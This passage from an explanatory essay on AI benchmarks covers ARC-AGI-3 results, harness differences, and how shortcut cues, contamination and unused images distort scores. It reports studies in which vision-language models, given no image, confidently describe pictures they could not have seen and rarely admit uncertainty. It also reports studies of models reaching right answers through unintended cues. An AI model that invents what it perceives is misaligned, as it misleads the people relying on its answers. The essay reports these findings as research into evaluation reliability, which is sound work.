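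### From under 1% to 100%

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of the four models listed at launch in March 2026. A player who matched the human baseline on the first level of each five-level game and then stopped would score 1/15, or 6.7%, so the leading models were failing almost from the start. The table shows later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
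|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00 |

The last two scores come from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for carrying reasoning over from one move to the next. On ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, still about twice what Claude Opus 5 had scored less than six weeks earlier. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that there was time to test that model at only one of its reasoning settings, so its score might have been higher.

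Progress on the games did not simply follow progress on the grid puzzles. All the models in the next table came out between August and November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.1 | 2.11 |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8 | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3 | 2.82 |

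Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on the grid puzzles and 70 points apart on the games. Differences in the harness may account for part of this. Several of the low scorers are also small, cheap models, which might manage a single puzzle but lose track of a game that lasts hundreds of moves. If developers trained their models on many grid puzzles, the ARC-AGI-2 scores are also weaker evidence of learning than they seem. Whatever the causes, a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is not enough to show that a model can learn an unfamiliar task by trying things out.

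### What went wrong in May

In May, ARC Prize studied 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to learn why the models had scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' written reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

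The most frequent failure was to identify what a key did but not how it helped solve the puzzle. In the puzzle cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth what the paint key did, but it never combined the two into a plan to copy the picture.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Pong or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. So knowledge beyond core knowledge did affect the results, in this case by making them worse.

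Models sometimes won a level despite misunderstanding the game's rules. In the game ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes. Having won once, Opus kept acting on its theory and never recovered.

Opus tended to settle on a theory early and act on it confidently, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including correct ones, but did not commit to any. In a game built on mirrored movement, it described the mirror effect and then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5's reasoning was taken from a special test mode and may differ somewhat from its reasoning in the normal runs, which did not return any.

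### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

Under the standard harness, a model can write notes to itself and carry them from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a kind of algebra. In a game with coloured parts that grow and shrink, one of its plans read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Other notes recorded the length of each part and which cell to click for each operation. A model can use notes like these to work out what a move will do before making it, which Opus never managed with the container and the paint.

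Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This surprised the organisers, who had expected even a successful AI to need much more exploration than a person. They found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

It is less certain that the notes caused the success. The organisers had seen similar but less precise notes from other models. Also, the figures on actions come from runs in which OpenAI's software preserved Astra's hidden reasoning, which nobody outside the company can read.

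There is some independent evidence that writing down the rules helps. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema, in which a model works roughly as follows:

1. It decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes the rules of the game as a computer program.
3. It checks the program's predictions against the moves made so far and corrects the program if they disagree.
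4. It uses the program to plan its next moves.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. The public games are easier than the private ones, and Zeng and colleagues reran the low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result. The gain is still very large, given that the model's weights did not change. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote such programs itself. For a maze game with guards, it wrote four programs to find its way, fight, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened.

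Astra's low number of actions does not show that it learns more efficiently than people in Chollet's full sense. His formula accounts for all the relevant knowledge a system had beforehand, and nobody knows how much of Astra's training was relevant to the games. The designers tried to limit this overlap by making new games that require only core knowledge. But a model trained extensively to write programs and solve puzzles has probably learned habits that help in any game with fixed rules.

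Astra was much less cost-efficient than people. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The human players received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Systems that run offline

The foundation's annual competition, ARC Prize, tests systems that run without internet access and so cannot call on GPT, Claude or any other online model. Winners have to publish their code. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. The results were announced on 4 December. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the puzzles were hidden. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize.

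Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The year before, it had won a trial competition on three hidden games with 12.58%. That earlier entry used a network that learned which actions would change the picture, and otherwise relied heavily on trial and error. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

A model that runs offline can still be large. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. Its language model has 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. At the usual 16 bits each, they would take up 352 gigabytes. Frieder removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at three bits per parameter. At three bits, all 176 billion would take up 66 gigabytes, which fits on the four graphics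 cards the entry used.

For each grid puzzle, several copies of the model work separately, each writing a program meant to turn the first grid of every pair into the second and testing it on the examples. Another step compares their solutions and revises the answers. In the games, the model tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful code. Its parameters do not change while it plays, so it learns each game only through these files and what it has just read. Astra used its notes in a similar way.

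Much smaller systems also exist, and many of them learn by test-time training. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, started with an untrained network and trained it for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The method has three main steps:

1. Convert every pair of grids into a sequence of symbols.
2. Train the network to continue these sequences, using about a thousand puzzles. These include the test puzzles' examples, but not their answers. Each puzzle has its own adjustable vector, in which the network can store what is special about that puzzle's rule.
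3. Give the network the new grid and have it continue the sequence, which produces the answer.

The network solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system that uses no neural network. AlexNot looks for the short program that best accounts for a puzzle's examples. It repeatedly alters candidate programs and keeps the better ones, guided by built-in detectors for core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, so the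 two approaches apparently solve different puzzles.

These small systems fit Chollet's original idea better than the winners. They start with little knowledge and see few examples, so the puzzles they solve are fairly direct evidence of efficient learning. But they solve far fewer puzzles and can do little else. The highest-scoring entries rely at least partly on large models that companies had already trained on enormous amounts of data.

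### Whether a perfect score means general AI

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that this was a historical claim rather than a measurement. Brockman suggested that people may one day look back on Astra as the beginning of that era. Bauschard prefers the term "proto-AGI" because the public evidence shows rapid learning but not robust ability across all of real life.

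ARC Prize, which organises ARC-AGI-3, calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not regard it as general AI. It defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By ARC Prize's own measure, Astra now learns these games with fewer actions than people do, so the remaining objection is that the games do not show it can learn every skill a human can. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action always has the same effect. A new job or a research project is rarely like that. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove general AI, so it did not add this condition after seeing Astra's results.

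Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees that the model is impressive but not proof of general AI. He has argued for years for systems that build explicit, symbolic models of the world, and he sees Astra's notes as vindication. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects Astra to do best where a program can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Its counting failures in HumanSightBench are a reason to take the question seriously, although counting objects in a picture is not open-ended and a program can easily check the answer.

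The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test the "invention gap" with tasks that require a new idea, not just the use of known ones. The organisers think leading models can now work through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and they give the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example. But a proof that had eluded mathematicians for so long very likely contained new ideas. To separate invention from the use of known ideas, the new test will probably have to let the player decide which problem is worth solving.

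## Right answers for the wrong reasons

In the game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 completed a level while acting on a false theory of what a click did. When this happens across a whole benchmark, the score overstates the system's ability. The cause is often a shortcut, a cue that lets a system find the right answer without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

Suppose a test of visual reasoning has 100 questions with four options each. In 60 of them the right option happens to be the longest, and in the other 40 length has nothing to do with the answer. A program that always picks the longest option will get, on average,

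60 + 40 × 1/4 = 70

questions right without any visual reasoning. A system that scores 85% on this test may have reasoned its way to only 20 of its answers. The cue could have given it 60, and guessing on the last 20 would give it another 5.

### Judging two sentences from one

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To build the two best-known datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid workers a sentence and asked them to write three more, one for each label. Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, a worker wrote that there are at least three people on the dock (which follows), that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family (which may or may not be true), and that she is not taking money for any of them (which contradicts it).

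Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple program to predict the label from the worker's sentence, without the original sentence. The program used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

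To contradict a sentence, the workers often added "no" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping. To write a sentence that followed from the original, they changed "dog" to "animal" or "beach" to "outdoors". When a sentence only had to be possible, they tended to add a reason or purpose. The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged these habits, because their example mentioned animals outdoors and puppies running to catch a stick.

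Gururangan and colleagues then classed test items as easy if the one-sentence program had got them right and hard if it had not. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its overall score of 86.5% was therefore partly due to the cues, though 72.7% is still about twice what guessing would give. Some of the hard items may also be hard for other reasons.

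Deleting the easy items does not solve the problem. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a sign that the answer is one of the other two labels. WinoGrande's filtering had a similar side effect when it removed one sentence of a pair and left the other.

Current language models can still use these cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from the sentences, which makes many items difficult or impossible for people. They measured how much of a model's performance survived as

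R = (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance).

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on MultiNLI, where chance is 33.3%. With every noun removed, it still scored about 68%, keeping 63% of its above-chance performance (its R). Seven language models that answered directly kept between 36% and 70% on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool a strong model and so left fewer cues. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items from each.

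To find out whether the models had memorised MultiNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some were in MultiNLI's style and some avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items. Seven models were also tested with only nouns and verbs left, which removes words such as "not" and "never", and these kept more of their performance on the items that avoided the cues. These results show that the models were using the cues, on items they could not have memorised. But with the sentences intact, the models also got 93% to 98% right on the items that avoided those cues, so they did not depend on them.

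### Rules that usually work

Other shortcuts involve both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems trained on MultiNLI had learned three rules:

- **Word overlap.** A sentence follows if all its words appear in the first one. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence.** A sentence follows if it appears as an unbroken string of words in the first one. By this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced".
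- **Constituent.** A sentence follows if it is a complete grammatical part of the first one. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept".

Models can learn these rules because they usually give the right answer. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 examples fit the word-overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

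All four systems tested did well on MultiNLI. On HANS, they were almost always right where the rules worked but mostly scored below 10% where the rules failed, although guessing would score 50%. The strongest system, BERT, got every item wrong in which two people swapped roles, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". *UNMASK* (2026) reports similar figures for BERT, with 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the word-overlap items where the rule fails. BERT's overall HANS score there was 52.4%, close to what guessing would score, because it followed a rule that works half the time.

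Part of the problem is the training data. McCoy and colleagues found that adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe. *UNMASK* describes a program that finds such cues automatically, so that developers can train a network to rely on them less. Training BERT this way raised its score on the difficult word-overlap items to 54.3%, which is still close to guessing, and results varied widely between training runs. It lowered BERT's score on MultiNLI by less than a point.

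Image classifiers also took a shortcut, in that they tended to recognize objects by texture rather than shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tested this with altered pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly go by shape in such pictures. A standard network trained on ImageNet gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% and divided almost all the rest between a kind of lemur and a black swan. ImageNet could not have revealed this, because an elephant in an ordinary photograph has both the skin and the shape of one. The same kind of network learned to go by shape when it was retrained on pictures whose textures had been replaced so that they no longer indicated the object.

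### Answering without looking

A vision-language model can also be right for the wrong reasons by ignoring the picture. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Seeing without Looking* using POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains a certain object. They randomly deleted some of the vectors that the image encoder passes to the language model. With 75% of the vectors deleted, the accuracy of two models, Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, fell by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with 25% of the vectors deleted than with none deleted.

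This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an encoder adjusts each vector using the others, so the remaining vectors may contain much of what was in the deleted ones. Lan and colleagues point this out, so they also altered the photographs. With 75% of the picture painted black, seven models still scored 76% to 81% on POPE, compared with 94% to 98% for the full picture. The visible quarter may well show part of the object, or enough of a kitchen to suggest a fork. With no picture, the models scored 50% to 57%, close to guessing, so they had certainly been using the image.

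Lan and colleagues then took questions whose right answer was "yes" and changed only the object each question was about. They painted the object black, following its outline, painted over the whole rectangle around it, or had Google's Gemini 3 replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model still said the object was there.

| Model | Unchanged | Outline black | Rectangle black | Object replaced |
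|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

A silhouette can be enough to recognise a baseball glove, so the black outline is not a fair test. The results in the last column are much harder to dismiss. Some of those answers may be correct, for example if a room had a second chair that Gemini left unchanged, but probably not a third to a half of them. The models seem to have judged partly from the rest of the scene. The change lowered the probability of "yes" relative to "no", but often not by enough to change the answer.

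The models also seldom indicated when they couldn't determine the answer. When Lan and colleagues removed the picture and added "unknown" as a possible answer, six of the seven models never chose it. The seventh, InternVL3-8B, chose it 11% of the time.

All of these are open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. The nearest equivalent for leading closed models is the *ReVSI* test with deleted objects, on which GPT-5.2 was wrong 26% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 38%. The open models' figures in the last column range from 27% to 63%, though the tasks differ.

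*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested closed models more broadly. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given questions from six image and video benchmarks, without the images and without being told that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy, and they often described the missing picture in detail. On a separate set of 200 questions with no pictures, the models responded more than 60% of the time by describing things they could not have seen.

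The 70% to 80% includes lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 got 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro right without the pictures, or 47.9%, and 76.0% with them, so by this measure it kept 63% of its accuracy. But guessing would score 25%, and by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's formula it kept

(47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) = 45%

of its above-chance performance. That is still a lot, especially since MMMU-Pro's designers had removed questions that text-only models could answer.

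Their filter for questions that can be answered without the picture may have been too weak. Researchers usually check for such questions by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess than when it answered as if it had the picture, so this check misses some of them.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a large benchmark of chest X-rays. On hidden test questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model had no access to the X-rays, the questions and options must have contained strong cues to the answers.

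A model can also answer without the picture by using background knowledge rather than a cue of that kind. A medical question may describe a patient's symptoms so fully that a good doctor could name the likely disease without the scan. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a similar effect in six models answering yes-or-no questions about biomedical research. Without the supporting text, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had already learned the answers.

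Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models under comparison gets right without the picture. This left about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on the one about microscope images fell from 68.8% to 23.2%. The lower score probably understates the model's ability, because the method also removes sound questions that a model guessed correctly by luck, and it keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

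This is much less of a problem with some newer benchmarks. On the 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored 34 to 61 points lower on the simplest version of the questions when the image was removed. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved only 9 of 85 problems with the image and 2 without it. A model can't do well on tests like these without using the picture, although it may still guess from the general scene.

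### Rules nobody intended

Even when a model uses all the evidence, it may find a pattern the designers didn't intend. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines this in ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-1 but simpler. Each puzzle is about one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Beger and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the finished grid and the rule in words, then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fits the examples, or wrong.

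In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the examples but gives the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the solver has to pick the colour in the middle. Claude listed the colours that occurred least often and chose the one with the second-smallest number, which happened to be right.

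With moderate reasoning effort and the ability to run programs, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because people gave no rule, or one too unclear to judge, for about 19% of their correct grids. If they had an unintended rule in mind in all of those cases, unintended rules would account for 26% of their correct grids, about the same as o3's share. That is unlikely, and if the missing and unclear rules resembled the clear ones, the share would be about 9%. A model may also have found its answer by a different rule from the one it stated, although the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

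A more serious objection is that people saw coloured grids while the models received rows of digits. People couldn't sort colours by number, but might have done so if they had seen digits too. Beger and colleagues reply that nobody has tested this and that they are disputing a different claim, that a high score on such puzzles shows humanlike abstraction. The reply succeeds against that claim, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between 27% and 7% comes from the models and how much from the digits.

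When the models received pictures instead, o3 solved only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. The same study therefore found a score that understated how well a model grasped the rules, as well as one that overstated it.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. A contaminated model can give the right answer from memory. Researchers have several ways to check for contamination, but each has a weakness.

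The most direct is to search the training data for long strings of words from the test. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, did this for five inference benchmarks and two models they had trained themselves. They estimated the gain from contamination as

gain = score on all items − score on items with no overlap.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 200 overlap with the model's training data. If the model gets 90% of those right and 70% of the other 800, it scores 74% overall, a gain of 4 points over its score on the questions without overlap. Madaan and colleagues found almost no such gain on any of the five benchmarks.

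Overlap with training text can also be harmless. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found 72% of the opening passages from one part of ANLI in a public collection of training text, because the passages come from Wikipedia. They found only 1% to 4% of the longer sentences that workers had written for the passages in ANLI or MultiNLI, and a model that hasn't seen those sentences has no answer to memorise. Items whose source text was in the collection held up no better than the others when words were removed.

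Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to judge from a model's behaviour whether it has already seen a test. One method is to hide a word in a test item and ask the model to fill it in, since a correct answer can suggest memorisation. In tests with paired sentences, Qwen3.8-27B first recovered 43% to 70% of the hidden words, but many of them also appeared in the other sentence, so the model could copy them. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the figure fell to between 23% and 35%, and no benchmark stood out. Items written after a model's training are a better check, though they have to be as difficult as the old ones.

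Keeping the test secret prevents direct copying, but a model can still learn what the questions are like. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours those digits stand for in ARC puzzles, so it must have learned the format from ARC material in its training data. *ARC Prize 2025* concludes that a benchmark with hidden puzzles is still open to a kind of contamination if its public and hidden puzzles are too similar. ARC Prize could not measure how much knowing the format had helped the model.

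Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the public ARC-AGI puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&", without changing the rules. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They suspect that the model was overfitted to the digits. But punctuation may also be harder for a language model to process for unrelated reasons, so training on ARC may not explain the whole drop. The model still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a format that was probably new to it.

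### What a test's name promises

Even without cues or contamination, a benchmark may measure something narrower than its name suggests. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues criticised researchers for treating ImageNet and GLUE as measures of general progress in vision and language understanding. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold odd assortments, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that any dataset is similarly a limited collection, made by particular people for particular purposes, so none can stand for a general ability. They want researchers to tie each benchmark to a specific task and to study errors as well as scores.

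Taken strictly, this would also rule out most tests for people, since every exam contains a limited set of questions. A sample can support a wider conclusion if there is a good argument that it represents the whole. But benchmark designers often give no such argument, as Bean and colleagues found for nearly half of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that ARC-AGI's grid puzzles test a fairly low-level, visual kind of abstraction, although the "A" in ARC stands for abstraction in general. It adds that a five-year-old's vision benefits from 500 million years of evolution, so a model that loses to a child on these puzzles may still be able to reason. This is a fair point about people, but most models receive the puzzles as digits, so the task is hardly visual for them. The same score may therefore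 reflect different abilities in a person and in a model.

### People use shortcuts too

Defenders of the models often reply that people take shortcuts too. Students rule out badly written options in multiple-choice exams, and some people in the ConceptARC study gave unintended rules. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that using a cue proves a lack of understanding. The models that relied on MultiNLI's cues did very well on new sentences that lacked those cues.

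This argument is less convincing as a defence of the scores. Designers usually try out their questions on people, so they tend to notice the cues that people would use. They are much less likely to notice that a program can pass a radiology exam from the wording of the questions, or identify an animal by the texture of its skin. We also know from long experience that a person who passes an exam can usually do related things it didn't test. We have much less experience with language models, and their abilities are often more uneven.

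A better defence is to test a model on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, as HANS does. BERT failed such a test in 2019. GPT-5 has since passed a similar one by Dentella and colleagues. It correctly answered all 40 questions about who did what to whom, including those where a passive verb reverses the usual order of the names.

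## Low scores that understate what a system can do

Looking-time experiments suggest that babies expect unsupported objects to fall. Babies also have poor control of their hands, so one who drops a favourite toy may still know something about gravity. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this example to argue that researchers should interpret machines' failures with the same care.

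This argument relies on a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965 between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who says "I swimmed" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim".

### Fair comparisons

Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. One is to give the machine human limits. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a neural network call a cat a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the network, only larger changes fooled it, and people who saw the altered pictures briefly also tended to say "dog".

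Another way to make the comparison fairer is to give people the same limits as the machine. Some networks labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but the label is less absurd than it looks because they had to pick from a fixed list. People who had to choose between "crossword puzzle" and labels such as "bagel" and "starfish" agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

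It can also help to test people and networks on different material. In one study, people recognised objects in small patches of a photograph but suddenly failed when the patches got slightly smaller, while networks got worse gradually. The researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit networks, the networks suddenly got worse too.

Some failures remain after such adjustments, which makes them better evidence that the ability is missing. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one of them sign language, and he learned some words but no grammar. Firestone's example for machines is image-recognition networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. They had the same two answers to choose from as people, so he thought the difference between networks and people was real. But the finding covered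 only those networks. In 2023, Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues reported that some newer networks with broader training could learn the distinction and apply it almost perfectly to unfamiliar shapes.

According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), language model researchers use Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance almost only to discount successes, although psychologists also use it to excuse failures. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition by Harding and Sharadin that allows for both uses. Under this definition, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries" under suitable conditions. It is hard to decide which conditions are suitable.

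### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra got its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 using the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize's name for the harness with OpenAI's own features. The table shows the model's scores (in per cent) under that harness and under the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, at each reasoning effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
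|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter and no reasoning, but 62.7% with maximum reasoning and no adapter. The higher-scoring run also cost about $7,000 less.

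OpenAI had identified the likely cause in July, while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly play these games although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames two features of the standard harness:

1. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn.
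2. When the conversation grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell there was room for only about 42 grids. In a longer game, the model lost its record of the early moves.

OpenAI changed both. Its software kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and, when the conversation became too long, summarised the older part, a step OpenAI calls compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

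How much each setting contributes is less clear. With reasoning switched off, Astra should have had no private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. This suggests that much of the gain, at least for Astra, comes from the handling of the history.

Comparisons between models can mislead when their scores were obtained under different conditions. Constantin notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score was on the public games and Opus 5's was on the harder private ones. If the two settings had also multiplied Sol's score on the private games by 38.3/13.3 ≈ 2.9, it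 would have reached about 22%, below Opus 5.

### Which number is the model's?

OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products, because those are the settings people use. It also trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. On this view, Astra's score is 99.9%, and 62.7% is what it gets when a harness removes part of its memory.

ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models under identical conditions, where each has to decide for itself what to write down. The organisers think a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

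A harness could also solve much of the task itself, so there has to be some limit on which harnesses are allowed. According to The Decoder, Chollet rules out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer, as long as the testers report them and the cost, but he concedes that this may leave companies on unequal terms. The rule makes a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's general settings and 95.35% with the harness that Zeng and colleagues built for these games.

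The adapter's score seems the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The human players kept their memory from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning imposes a limit they did not have. The standard score still helps measure a narrower skill, keeping useful notes.

The choice also affects which model ranks first. Faisal reports that on the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. On ARC Prize's main list, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and the other two score between 97% and 98%.

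### What "100%" means for people

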